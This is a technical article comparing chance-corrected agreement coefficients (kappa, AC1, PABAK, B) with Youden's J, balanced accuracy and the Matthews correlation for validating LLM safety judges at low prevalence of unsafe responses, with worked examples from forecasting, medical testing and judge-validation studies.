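AC1 and B both rank the judge that catches nothing above the one that catches 40 of 50 unsafe responses. PABAK scores the second judge higher, but only by 0.004, because it makes two fewer errors. On Finley's table, all three replacements score a forecaster who never predicts a tornado above Finley.

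AC1 ranks the two judges in the wrong order because it penalises a judge for using the rare label. The example judge's 78 flags make the labels more mixed, which raises the amount of guessing estimated by Gwet's formula. The estimated share of responses that involve a guess is 24% for this judge and 10% for the one that always answers "safe".

At 5% prevalence the two scores are close, and their order would reverse if the useful judge caught one more unsafe response and raised one fewer false alarm. When 0.5% of responses are unsafe, the gap is much wider, with an AC1 of 0.957 for the useful judge and 0.995 for the constant judge. When half are unsafe, AC1 ranks them correctly, with 0.76 for the useful judge and 0.20 for the constant judge.

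Gwet's model cannot describe a judge that always answers "safe". The model assumes that raters either know the answer or toss a fair coin, which makes each rater's sensitivity equal to their specificity, but this judge has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1. Human annotators can behave this way too. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms, kappa was 0.000 on subsets where one annotator gave every case the more common label, and the paper relied on AC1 and raw agreement to call reliability strong.

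Random labels can also get a high AC1. Two raters who each call a random 5% of responses unsafe will have an AC1 of about 0.895. The two raters in *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, each accepted 95% of the items, and their AC1 was 0.894. The paper reports that figure but does not claim high chance-corrected agreement.

### Simulations and constructed tables

Evidence for the replacements comes from several kinds of comparison, beginning with Gwet's own simulation. He set 95% of cases to be positive and gave each of two raters a fixed probability of guessing, 5% or 20%. Guesses were coin tosses, and all other ratings were correct. Over 500 samples at each of several sizes, kappa underestimated the true reliability by 32% to 60% on average, PABAK by 4% to 12%, and AC1 by at most 2.1%.

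Vach and Gerke object that Gwet's simulation took its "true" reliability from the same model he used to derive AC1, so AC1 could be expected to come closest to it. The simulation shows that AC1 works well if raters behave as the model assumes, but not whether they do.

One of Gwet's examples shows how much the choice of target matters. Two raters classify 125 people and agree that 118 are positive. Of the other seven, one rater marks two negative and the other rater marks the remaining five negative. Gwet says these raters should have high reliability, and AC1 is 0.94, while kappa is −0.02. But the raters disagree about every person either of them marked negative, which matters to anyone who needs to know which people are negative.

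Shankar and Bangdiwala compared the coefficients on 14 constructed tables of 100 cases each. They also plotted the coefficients against prevalence for four combinations of sensitivity and specificity. Three of the tables show the pattern.

| Both yes / only A / only B / both no | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 9 / 6 / 45 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
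| 90 / 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.895 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend B, largely because it stays near observed agreement when labels are skewed. But in the second table, the raters again never agree on the rare label. The third table has exactly the counts that two people tossing coins would be expected to produce, and B is still 0.25. They regard this as an advantage, although it means that B doesn't remove chance agreement in the way the other measures try to.

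*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) plots kappa and AC1 against prevalence. Kappa began to drop noticeably once one outcome made up more than 60% of cases, while AC1 stayed in line with observed agreement. The curves assume that both raters have the same sensitivity and specificity, and that sensitivity equals specificity, so they can't represent a judge that recognises safe responses better than unsafe ones. Under these assumptions observed agreement doesn't depend on prevalence, so a coefficient that follows it will look stable.

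In a real example from the same paper, three evaluators judged, among other things, whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. Kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881, a value Zec and colleagues call plausible. They report an observed agreement of 0.842, which is lower than AC1, although AC1 can't exceed observed agreement. The 0.842 appears to be the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed (48 of 57). The average agreement over pairs of evaluators would be about 0.895.

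If so, the low kappa looks fair. One evaluator found four community trials, another found six and the third found none. Since nine trials were in dispute, the two evaluators who used the label can have agreed on only one. On a second question, about trial design, AC1 was 0.781 and kappa was 0.230. Zec and colleagues say that the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the less common designs from the usual one, but still suggest that it might always be appropriate to use AC1.

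### An experiment with known reliability

The best evidence for the replacements is an experiment with real raters. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen. They assembled 384 sessions of 100 pairs each from 9,950 pairs of ratings, varying the difficulty, the number of labels (two to eight) and the skew.

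The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which answers were wrong. They designed the task so that anyone guessing would choose between the two longest bars, so lucky agreement on the right answer should be about as common as agreement on the wrong one. They therefore doubled the rate of agreement on the wrong answer to estimate chance agreement, subtracted this from observed agreement, and called the result the true reliability.

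| | Share of variation in true reliability explained | Mean error | Average at 50:50 | Average at 99:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reliability | | | 0.550 | 0.560 |
| Raw agreement | 0.84 | 0.130 | 0.688 | 0.690 |
| AC1 | 0.72 | 0.093 | 0.592 | 0.619 |
| S | 0.69 | 0.096 | 0.560 | 0.561 |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.324 | 0.372 | 0.044 |

Skew barely affected how well the raters reproduced each other's answers, but it pushed kappa almost to zero, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses kappa to measure reproducibility. Raw agreement predicted reliability better than any of the coefficients meant to improve on it, including AC1. AC1's estimate of chance agreement explained less than 8% of the variation in actual chance agreement, which depended mainly on the difficulty of the task. Zhao and colleagues attribute the small errors of AC1 and S partly to wrong assumptions that happened to cancel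 out.

Averaging over sessions with different numbers of labels also makes S look more accurate than it is, because its underestimates and overestimates partly cancel. In sessions with two labels, the true reliability averaged 0.537, while S averaged 0.402 and AC1 0.470. In sessions with eight labels, the true reliability averaged 0.578, and S and AC1 were both too high, at 0.641 and 0.664.

The definition of true reliability also matters. Raw agreement averaged 0.685 and chance agreement 0.130, and the target was the difference, 0.555. Even a coefficient that used the exact chance agreement would have missed this target, because it would divide the difference by 1 − 0.130 and give 0.64.

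The experiment provides limited evidence about rare harms because the raters didn't know how common each answer was, so they had no reason to favour the common one. An annotator who has just read 200 harmless replies might well expect the next to be harmless too. Zhao and colleagues propose testing such expectations, including in AI raters, which developers can program to have them.

True reliability also gives no special weight to the rare answer. In the most skewed sessions, about 1 case in 100 belonged to the rarer of the two main answers, while the raters disagreed on about 31 in 100. Their labels would have been almost useless for finding that one case. This weakness shows up in the kappa of 0.044 but not in the true reliability of 0.560.

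### Which question each coefficient answers

As in the dispute over kappa's low values, the two sides want a coefficient to measure different things. Defenders of the replacements want to know whether another rater would give the same labels, while critics want to know whether the labels distinguish one kind of case from the other. Vach and Gerke say that urging researchers to switch to AC1 and then describe it in the terms used for kappa amounts to "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

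The defenders have a good case on reproducibility, and Zhao and colleagues' experiment supports it. But raw agreement measures reproducibility in units readers already understand. PABAK only rescales raw agreement, which is defensible when the natural comparison is with two people tossing coins. AC1 is defensible when raters are sure of most cases and don't lean towards either label on the rest. This might describe trained annotators checking clear-cut facts, but it probably doesn't describe an LLM judge that tends to answer "safe" when unsure. B is most useful with its chart, which shows how little of the area belongs to the rare label.

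AC1 also varies less from sample to sample. In Gwet's simulation with 100 cases and 5% guessing, its standard deviation was about 0.03, compared with 0.16 for kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a 2022 study that found similar results for larger groups of raters and recommends AC1 for small, skewed samples. AC1 is stable partly because it gives the rare label so little weight. A sample with five unsafe responses contains little information about whether raters can recognise them, and a steady AC1 hides that uncertainty. *Multi-Label Agreement* also reports Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and so estimates a different quantity.

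None of the replacements is defensible as the only figure reported for a detection task, because each can give a score above 0.9 to a judge that finds nothing.

### Why AC1 can't be read on kappa's scale

Researchers often describe AC1 with Landis and Koch's bands for kappa, where anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". AC1 can't be lower than 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the proportion of cases on which the raters agree, so two raters who agree on at least 91% of cases always reach that band, regardless of which labels they agree on. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a video benchmark, uses the bands to describe an AC1 of 0.879 as substantial to near-perfect agreement. Its annotators agreed on 91% of cases, which is enough to guarantee the top band.

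In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) also call the bands inappropriate for AC1. They suggest reporting two or more coefficients, which should point in the same direction. With skewed labels, kappa and AC1 often point in different directions, even for a good judge. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could be useful with bands of its own, and criticise a meta-analysis that combined AC1 values with kappas.

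Bands made for AC1 would have to change with the label frequencies, because the AC1 of random raters depends on those frequencies. In the running example, two raters who labelled 5% and 7.8% of responses unsafe at random would have an AC1 of 0.863. The judge's AC1 of 0.945 is about 60% of the way from there to perfect agreement, and this fraction is exactly the judge's kappa. For any two raters, rescaling AC1 so that random raters with the same label frequencies score zero and perfect agreement scores one gives Cohen's kappa.

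## Balanced accuracy, Youden's J and the Matthews correlation when true labels are known

Kappa and its replacements would not change if the human reviewers and the judge swapped places in the running example. That symmetry suits two annotators of the same standing, but not a judge scored against trusted labels, where every disagreement counts as the judge's mistake.

Ebert and Milne explain the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes "butter", that mistake is in the record. Forecasters and judges are in the detective's position.

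Because kappa treats the raters as equals, swapping the numbers of misses and false alarms also leaves it unchanged. Ebert and Milne compare two forecasters who each got 505 of 511 forecasts right. One missed 1 of 6 events and raised 5 false alarms, while the other missed 5 of 10 events and raised 1 false alarm. Kappa is 0.62 for both.

### Youden's J

The measure that C. S. Peirce applied to Finley's tornado forecasts in 1884 keeps the two kinds of error apart. William Youden proposed it again for medical tests in 1950, and it now usually has his name:

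J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Youden's J equals sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, the share of negative cases that the judge wrongly flags. J is 1 for a perfect judge and negative for one that flags a larger share of safe responses than of unsafe ones. It is 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76 for the example judge and 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.52 for Finley. The two forecasters with the same kappa have J values of 0.82 and 0.50.

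Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. Balanced accuracy is 0.88 for the example judge and 0.76 for Finley.

Suppose a system ignores the content of each case and flags a share g of all cases. Its sensitivity and false-alarm rate are both g, so J is 0 and balanced accuracy is 0.5, apart from sampling variation. This holds at any prevalence for a coin toss (g = 0.5), "always safe" (g = 0) and "always unsafe" (g = 1).

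Peirce's derivation also gives a simple meaning to values of J between 0 and 1. Suppose a judge who is always right decides a share i of the responses, and a second judge decides the rest by flagging a share r of them at random. The sensitivity of the pair is i + (1 − i)r and the false-alarm rate is (1 − i)r, so J, the difference between them, is i. The example judge therefore performs like someone who looks up the right answer for 76% of the responses and flags one in six of the others at random. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, simulated this with students who copy a quarter, a half or three quarters of the answers to a yes/no exam and guess the rest. J matched the copied share however skewed the answer key or the guesses were.

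Ebert and Milne derive J in another way, which shows how it differs from kappa. Random verdicts at the judge's flagging rate would be right on about 880 of the 1,000 responses. The judge is right on 952, which is 72 more. A perfect judge would flag only 50 responses and be right on all 1,000. Random verdicts at that rate would be right on 905, which is 95 fewer. J is the judge's gain over chance divided by the perfect judge's gain, 72/95, or 0.76.

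Kappa divides the same 72 by 120, the difference between 880 and 1,000. But no judge could exceed its chance score by 120. A judge that flags 78 responses when only 50 are unsafe can't get all 1,000 right, and one that flags exactly the 50 unsafe responses has a chance score above 880. Ebert and Milne call this idea of the best possible performance incoherent, though they accept kappa as a measure of the share of chance errors a judge avoids.

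A forecaster can't raise J simply by giving the common answer more often, either. Withdrawing about half of Finley's tornado forecasts at random, as Stephenson does with a coin toss, improves Finley's accuracy but cuts his J from 0.52 to 0.26.

### The Matthews correlation

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the judge's verdicts, with "unsafe" coded as 1 and "safe" as 0. If TP and TN are the numbers of unsafe and safe responses the judge gets right, FP is the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses, then

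MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TP + FP)(TN + FN)]

In the running example, the Matthews correlation is (40 × 912 − 38 × 10) / √(50 × 950 × 78 × 922) = 0.62. If a judge gives every response the same label, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and analysts usually set the result to zero.

Chicco and colleagues show how MCC relates to J. If p is the prevalence and f is the share of responses the judge flags,

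MCC = J × √[p(1 − p) / f(1 − f)]

The table uses this formula for a judge that keeps its sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.96 while prevalence changes.

| Share of responses that are unsafe | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the judge flags | 42% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| J | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| MCC | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Kappa | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

MCC falls for the same reason as kappa: false alarms keep f near 4% while p shrinks towards zero.

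MCC is also the geometric mean of J and the value J would take if the judge's verdicts were treated as the truth and the labels as the test. In Finley's case, swapping forecasts and observations reduces J from 0.52 to 0.27. The product of these two values is 0.142, the score that Doolittle gave Finley in December 1884, and its square root is Finley's MCC, 0.38. Ebert and Milne object to Doolittle's score because one of its two factors measures the weather against the forecasts, and the same objection applies to MCC.

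### One number with five names

Studies of LLM judges often report several correlations side by side. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, point out that Pearson's r, Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau-b, phi and MCC are always equal on yes/no data, unless one rater gives every case the same label, which leaves all five undefined.

Phi and MCC are both names for Pearson's correlation between two yes/no variables. Spearman's rho has the same value for these variables. It is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks, and ranking only replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers in the same order, which doesn't change the correlation.

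Kendall's tau-b compares the labels and verdicts on pairs of responses. A pair counts for the judge if the labels and the verdicts both mark the same response as unsafe and the other as safe, and against the judge if they mark opposite responses as unsafe. In the running example, 40 × 912 = 36,480 pairs count for the judge and 10 × 38 = 380 count against it. The two responses have different labels in 50 × 950 pairs and different verdicts in 78 × 922 pairs. Tau-b is the number of pairs for the judge minus the number against, divided by the geometric mean of these two totals, which is also the formula for MCC.

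Three matching correlations in a results table therefore count as one piece of evidence. The coefficients are guaranteed to be equal only when there are two labels. They can differ if a judge grades on a scale of 1 to 5 or may answer "cannot assess".

Only kappa adds information. Its numerator is the same as MCC's, apart from a factor of two, but its denominator uses an arithmetic mean instead of a geometric mean. Kappa is therefore never further from zero than MCC. The two are equal only when the judge flags the same share of cases as the human labels, or when both are zero. In the table above, the gap between kappa and MCC is negligible at 50% prevalence but wide at 0.5%, where the judge flags nearly nine times as many responses as are unsafe.

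This is compatible with Feinstein and Cicchetti's second paradox, in which raters with different flagging rates get a higher kappa. When judges A and B agreed on 60 of 100 responses, kappa rose from 0.20 to 0.31 as their rates moved apart, but MCC rose further, from 0.20 to 0.43. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest using the gap between MCC and kappa to measure how far a judge's flagging rate differs from the human rate. Comparing the two rates directly is easier and also shows which is higher.

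### How a judge shrinks the difference between two models

Developers mostly use judges to compare models, for example to see whether a new version breaks a rule less often than the old one. Collot and colleagues at Meta argue that J is the right measure for choosing a judge for this purpose. Their argument applies to judges that assess one response at a time. They write that when a judge picks the better of two responses, the labels are naturally balanced and plain accuracy is enough.

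The derivation is short. If a share x of a model's responses are violations, the judge correctly flags sensitivity × x of them and wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − x). The measured violation rate is the sum, which rearranges to

measured rate = (1 − specificity) + J × x

The first term is the same for every model, so it disappears when one measured rate is subtracted from another:

measured difference = J × true difference

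The example judge would report violation rates of 7.8% and 11.6% for two chatbots whose true rates are 5% and 10%. The measured difference is 3.8 points, which is 76% of the true difference of 5 points. A judge that ignores the responses has a J of zero and would find no difference between any two models.

The ratio between the models doesn't survive as well. If the true rates were 0.5% and 1%, the judge would report 4.4% and 4.8%. The second chatbot breaks the rule twice as often, but its measured rate is only 9% higher. (Evaluators who know the judge's error rates can run the formula backwards to estimate the true rates.)

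Collot and colleagues apply J to the two judges from the first section, both of which are less accurate than always answering "no violation". The labelled set has 83 violations among 1,000 responses. The kappa and MCC values in the table were calculated for this report from their counts.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 | 47 |
| Violations missed | 20 | 36 |
| Acceptable responses flagged | 133 | 69 |
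| Acceptable responses passed | 784 | 848 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| MCC | 0.427 | 0.423 |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Judge B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and kappa, while Judge A scores higher on J and balanced accuracy. Accuracy is unreliable here because the constant answer scores 0.917. Choosing between kappa and J is harder, because the constant answer scores zero on both.

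### What the choice of J assumes

Judge A catches 16 more violations than Judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so Judge A has the lower accuracy. J gives equal weight to the two error rates. A miss adds 1/83 to one rate and a false alarm adds 1/917 to the other, so a miss lowers J about 11 times as much as a false alarm does, and Judge A has the higher J.

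Neither exchange rate is based on an estimate of harm. A team whose reviewers read every flagged response might find that a false alarm does more than a quarter as much harm as a miss, and should then prefer Judge B. The rate built into J also changes with the share of unsafe responses in the labelled set. It is 19 to 1 in the running example and 199 to 1 when 0.5% of responses are unsafe.

Ebert and Milne consider this useful for forecasting disasters, because J is one of the few scores that penalise misses more heavily when events are rare. They acknowledge that it would be a drawback for events that are severe but common. In adversarial tests where nearly every attack succeeds, one false alarm would lower J more than many missed violations would.

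For comparing models, Collot and colleagues have a better reason for equal weights, which is that the two error rates shrink the difference equally. But a large measured difference is not always easy to detect, because false alarms also add noise. The effect of that noise follows from three steps:

1. Suppose evaluators collect n responses from each of two models whose true violation rates are close to p and differ by a small amount d. With trusted labels, the standard error of the measured difference is √[2p(1 − p)/n].
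2. With a judge that flags a share f of responses, the measured difference is J × d and its standard error is √[2f(1 − f)/n].
3. Dividing each difference by its standard error, and then the judge's result by that for trusted labels, gives J × √[p(1 − p) / f(1 − f)].

This is the formula for MCC. J is the fraction of the true difference between two models that appears in the judge's verdicts, while MCC, calculated at the models' prevalence, measures how large that remaining difference is relative to sampling noise. The number of responses needed is inversely proportional to the square of MCC. At 5% prevalence, 1,000 verdicts from the example judge detect a small difference about as well as 380 trusted labels would. At 0.5% they do only as well as about 70, although J is 0.76 in both cases.

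The MCCs of Judges A and B are almost identical, so near 8.3% prevalence they would need about the same number of responses to tell two models apart. J makes Judge A look much better than that. In another case in the paper, with 200 violations among 1,000 responses, J picks the wrong judge for this task. One judge catches 50 violations with 20 false alarms and has a J of 0.225. The other catches 40 with no false alarms and has a J of 0.20. Their MCCs are 0.35 and 0.41, and the judge that J prefers would need about a third more responses to detect the same small difference. (These are also new calculations. They treat the counts as the judges' exact error rates.)

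Collot and colleagues also tested their recommendation by simulation. Each of 100,000 scenarios had five models with violation rates between 1% and 50%, and three judges with sensitivities and false-alarm rates drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The best judge was the one whose measured violation rates ranked the most pairs of models correctly. They then used each metric to choose a judge on a separate labelled set.

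| Metric used to choose | Picked the best of three judges |
|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% |
| Macro-F1 (mean of the F1 scores of both classes) | 70.7% |
| Accuracy | 67.5% |
| F1 | 61.7% |

Choosing at random would succeed about a third of the time. The average loss from choosing the wrong judge was 0.033 of the model pairs with balanced accuracy and 0.067 with accuracy. Accuracy's loss more than doubled as the labelled sets went from roughly balanced to between 0.5% and 5% violations, and it became the worst of the four metrics. (The paper's main text says that each judge rated 200 responses per model and 800 labelled cases, while its appendix says 2,000 of each.)

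The simulation is good evidence against choosing judges by accuracy when violations are rare, but weaker evidence about choices like the one between Judges A and B. Half of the simulated judges have a negative J, which means they flag a larger share of acceptable responses than of violations and tend to rank the models backwards. Such judges are easy to detect with J, but a team choosing between two working LLM judges rarely encounters one. The simulation also left out MCC and kappa.

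Youden's J is a chance-corrected score. Subtracting the chance score of 0.5 from balanced accuracy and dividing by the remaining 0.5 gives exactly J, which is the same rescaling that benchmark authors apply to accuracy. Collot and colleagues themselves note that J is zero for random guessing. One of their reasons for rejecting kappa, that "correcting for chance is irrelevant when the ground truth is known," would therefore also count against J. A better form of the objection is that kappa's chance score depends on how often the judge flags responses and how common violations are in the labelled set, while the chance score of balanced accuracy is always 0.5.

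### The case for MCC

MCC has strong advocates in biostatistics. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommended it over F1 and accuracy, which can be inflated on imbalanced data. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, proposed that MCC also replace the area under the ROC curve as the standard metric. That area is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. A judge that returns only yes or no produces a single point on the ROC plot instead of a curve, and J is the height of that point above the line for random guessing.

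They argue against J in the 2021 paper with Tötsch. A high MCC guarantees that four rates are all high: sensitivity, specificity, precision, and the share of negative results that are correct. A high J guarantees only three of them. In one of the paper's examples, a test detects 100 of 101 sick people and wrongly flags 5,000 of 99,900 healthy ones. J is 0.94, but MCC is 0.14 and only 2% of the people the test flags are sick.

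Chicco and colleagues don't conclude from this that the test is close to guessing. A positive result makes illness about 19 times as likely as before, and a negative result almost rules it out, so the test could help doctors decide whom to examine further. But when they reverse the imbalance, with 100,000 positive cases and 10 negative ones, they call a J of 0.80 "clearly misleading" because almost all the negative results are wrong. As they point out, this is close to the first example with the labels swapped. In both examples, J correctly measures how well the test separates the two kinds of case, and MCC is low because one of the test's two results is usually wrong.

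The second example has a different weakness, which is that it includes only ten negative cases. Nine were classified correctly, giving a specificity of 0.90 with a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.98. Using a different coefficient can't make up for having so few negative cases.

The paper also finds that only J and balanced accuracy measure how far a classifier is from random guessing, and it advises against comparing MCCs from different datasets. In its example, one classifier is right on 70% of each class in a balanced dataset, and a better one is right on 80% of each class in a dataset where only 5% of cases are positive. The better classifier has a lower MCC (0.3 compared with 0.4) but a higher J (0.6 compared with 0.4).

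The paper says it may be best to ignore MCC when the prevalence of a test set is arbitrary, as it is when researchers decide how many healthy volunteers to recruit. The same applies to a labelled set for a safety judge if the people who built the set chose how many violations to include.

Stephenson notes that J has a weakness too, because errors in a very large class barely affect it. If Finley had raised 144 false alarms instead of 72, his J would have fallen only from 0.52 to 0.50, but the share of his tornado forecasts that came true would have fallen from 28% to 16%.

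J is therefore better for comparing judges tested on different labelled sets, and MCC is better for predicting how a judge will perform at one particular prevalence. Evaluators can avoid choosing between them by publishing sensitivity and specificity, with the number of cases used to calculate each. Readers can then add the two rates and subtract 1 to get J, and use the formula above to calculate MCC at whatever prevalence they expect.

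### Sensitivity and specificity can change too

All of this assumes that a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on another set of responses. Changing the proportion of unsafe responses doesn't by itself alter either rate, but the responses themselves usually change as well.

Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that most conditions lie on a continuum and that tests make most of their errors near the cut-off. A pregnancy test would look more accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most women are clearly pregnant or clearly not, than in the wider community, where some are in the first days of pregnancy.

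They illustrate the size of the effect with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study of hospital patients with the infection and orthopaedic patients without it, sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population they are 72% and 92%, so J falls from 0.94 to 0.64. At a prevalence of 10%, a doctor who relied on that study would think a positive result meant a 78% chance of infection, when the real chance was 50%.

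The pattern also appears in real data. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests from 552 meta-analyses and divided the studies in each meta-analysis into quarters by prevalence. The odds of detecting a true case were 1.47 times as high in the highest-prevalence quarter as in the lowest, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high.

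Changes of that size would take the example judge's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.85 and its specificity from 0.96 to 0.92. Its J would rise only from 0.76 to 0.77 because the two changes nearly cancel, but its false-alarm rate would double. The study found an association but couldn't isolate the cause. Murad and colleagues mention differences in disease severity, in how patients reached the clinic and in the quality of the reference diagnosis.

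An LLM judge could easily have the same problem as the hospital study. Testing it on a labelled set of blatant violations and harmless small talk would probably overstate how well it handles a well-trained chatbot whose rare violations are subtle.

Error rates can also depend on which model wrote the responses. Collot and colleagues assume they don't, but list this assumption as a limitation because LLM judges sometimes favour their own outputs or those of related models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the assumption by having LLM judges mark exam answers as right or wrong.

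| Judge | Subject | J on answers from Gemma 3 12B | J on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large | Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The differences between the two columns are within sampling error in mathematics but not in biology, where the 95% interval for Gemma 4's difference runs from 0.19 to 0.51. Favouritism towards a related model can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Large shows a similar difference and belongs to neither model's family.

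When a judge's error rates differ between two models, the measured difference between the models no longer equals J times the true difference, and it can even have the opposite sign. Evaluators can't detect this from a J calculated on responses from one model or a mixture of several, so they have to measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each model they compare.

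## What agreement studies of LLM judges report

Before relying on an LLM judge, researchers usually compare its judgments with people's on a sample of cases. They often report the result as a single figure, such as "85% agreement" or "a kappa of 0.75". Its meaning depends on how common each label was, which cases the researchers left out, how they treated answers like "tie" or "cannot assess", and how they combined results from different questions.

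### How researchers validate a judge

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) wanted an LLM judge that could spot unsafe chatbot replies to people with symptoms of psychosis, and they followed a typical procedure in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*.

1. They adapted 16 user messages from published case descriptions and collected a reply to each from four models.
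2. With psychologists and psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes/no questions about a reply, such as whether it validates the user's delusion.
3. Two people independently answered all seven questions for the 64 replies, which made 448 judgements each. Their kappa was 0.80.
4. The two raters discussed the cases on which they disagreed and settled on a consensus label.
5. Three LLM judges, none of which had written any of the replies, answered the same questions, and the researchers compared their answers with the consensus.

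Kappa was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three had a kappa of 0.74. Gemini's lead over the vote amounts to about two of the 448 judgements, so it isn't evidence that one judge works better than three.

Gemini's 0.75 measures its agreement with the two raters' consensus, while the 0.80 measures the raters' agreement with each other, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that the judge is almost as good as a person. When two people disagree on a yes/no question, the consensus matches one of their answers, so on average each disagrees with the consensus half as often as with the other. If the answers split about evenly between yes and no, a kappa of 0.80 between the raters implies about 0.90 between each rater and the consensus. That is a fairer benchmark for the judge, though it favors the raters because they set the consensus themselves.

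Agreement on individual cases is also a poor guide to the scores a judge will produce. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, preferred kappa to percentage agreement because judges with high percentage agreement could still give very different scores to the models they marked. Suppose a model answers 1,000 exam questions and gets 600 right. A lenient judge accepts all 600 right answers and 100 wrong ones, for a score of 70%. A strict judge rejects all the wrong answers and 100 right ones, for a score of 50%. Both judges agree with the human markers 90% of the time.

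Kappa is 0.78 for the lenient judge and 0.80 for the strict one, so it doesn't reveal the problem either, but comparing their scores with the human score of 60% does. Leniency is a concern in practice, since Reese and colleagues note that Thakur's team found it in the judges they tested.

### An audit of 24 papers

Rao and Callison-Burch examined 24 papers on LLM judges and similar evaluators to see which statistics the papers used. They assigned each paper to the category most relevant to their analysis.

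| Category | Papers | Usual statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Graded scores, such as 1 to 5 | 11 | Pearson, Spearman or Kendall correlations |
| Choice between two responses | 7 | Agreement, accuracy, win rate, F1 |
| Yes/no verdicts | 3 | Varies: agreement, classifier-style measures, or correlations of total scores |
| Several judges together | 2 | Depends on the task |
| More than two categories | 1 | Cohen's kappa |

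The choice of statistic mostly depends on the kind of answer the judge gives, which is reasonable. The audit's example of good practice is JUDGE-BENCH, which compares judges with people on 20 tasks. It uses kappa for categories, Spearman's correlation for graded scores and Krippendorff's alpha for agreement among the human annotators.

Rao and Callison-Burch warn that five correlations are the same number on yes/no data. None of the 24 papers clearly makes the mistake of reporting several of them for such data. The papers that report several do so for graded scores, where the correlations can differ. The more common failing is in how the papers handle ties, refusals, unreadable outputs and "cannot assess" answers. Some exclude them and others count them as one of the valid labels, but the papers almost never present this as a deliberate choice.

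### Ties and abstentions

Rao and Callison-Burch show the effect of that choice with an invented example. A person and a judge each decide whether 100 responses meet a criterion, and both may answer "cannot assess".

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Judge: cannot assess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: met | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Human: not met | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Human: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
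| Total | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

There are three common ways to score this table.

- **Exclude the abstentions.** On 70 responses, both the person and the judge gave a definite answer. They agreed on 30 + 20 = 50 of them, or 71%. Chance agreement is (40/70)² + (30/70)² = 0.51, so kappa is 0.42.
- **Count "cannot assess" as "not met".** All 100 responses now count. The two agree on 30 that are met and 20 + 5 + 5 + 10 = 40 that are not, or 70%. Chance agreement is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505, and kappa is 0.39.
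- **Keep three labels.** They agree on 30 + 20 + 10 = 60%. Chance agreement is 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 0.365, and kappa is 0.37.

F1 for "met" is 0.75 with the first method and 0.67 with the second. All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first method measures agreement when both raters give a definite answer. The second measures whether they agree on which responses clearly meet the criterion, and the third measures whether they choose the same answer out of three.

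The differences can be much larger when a judge abstains on the cases it would get wrong. The judge in the running example makes 48 errors on 1,000 responses, missing 10 unsafe ones and wrongly flagging 38 safe ones. If it instead answered "cannot assess" on exactly those 48, excluding them would give a kappa of 1.00, even though the calculation would omit a fifth of the unsafe responses. A developer who lets undecided responses through would count them as safe and get 0.88, while one who blocks them would count them as unsafe and get 0.71.

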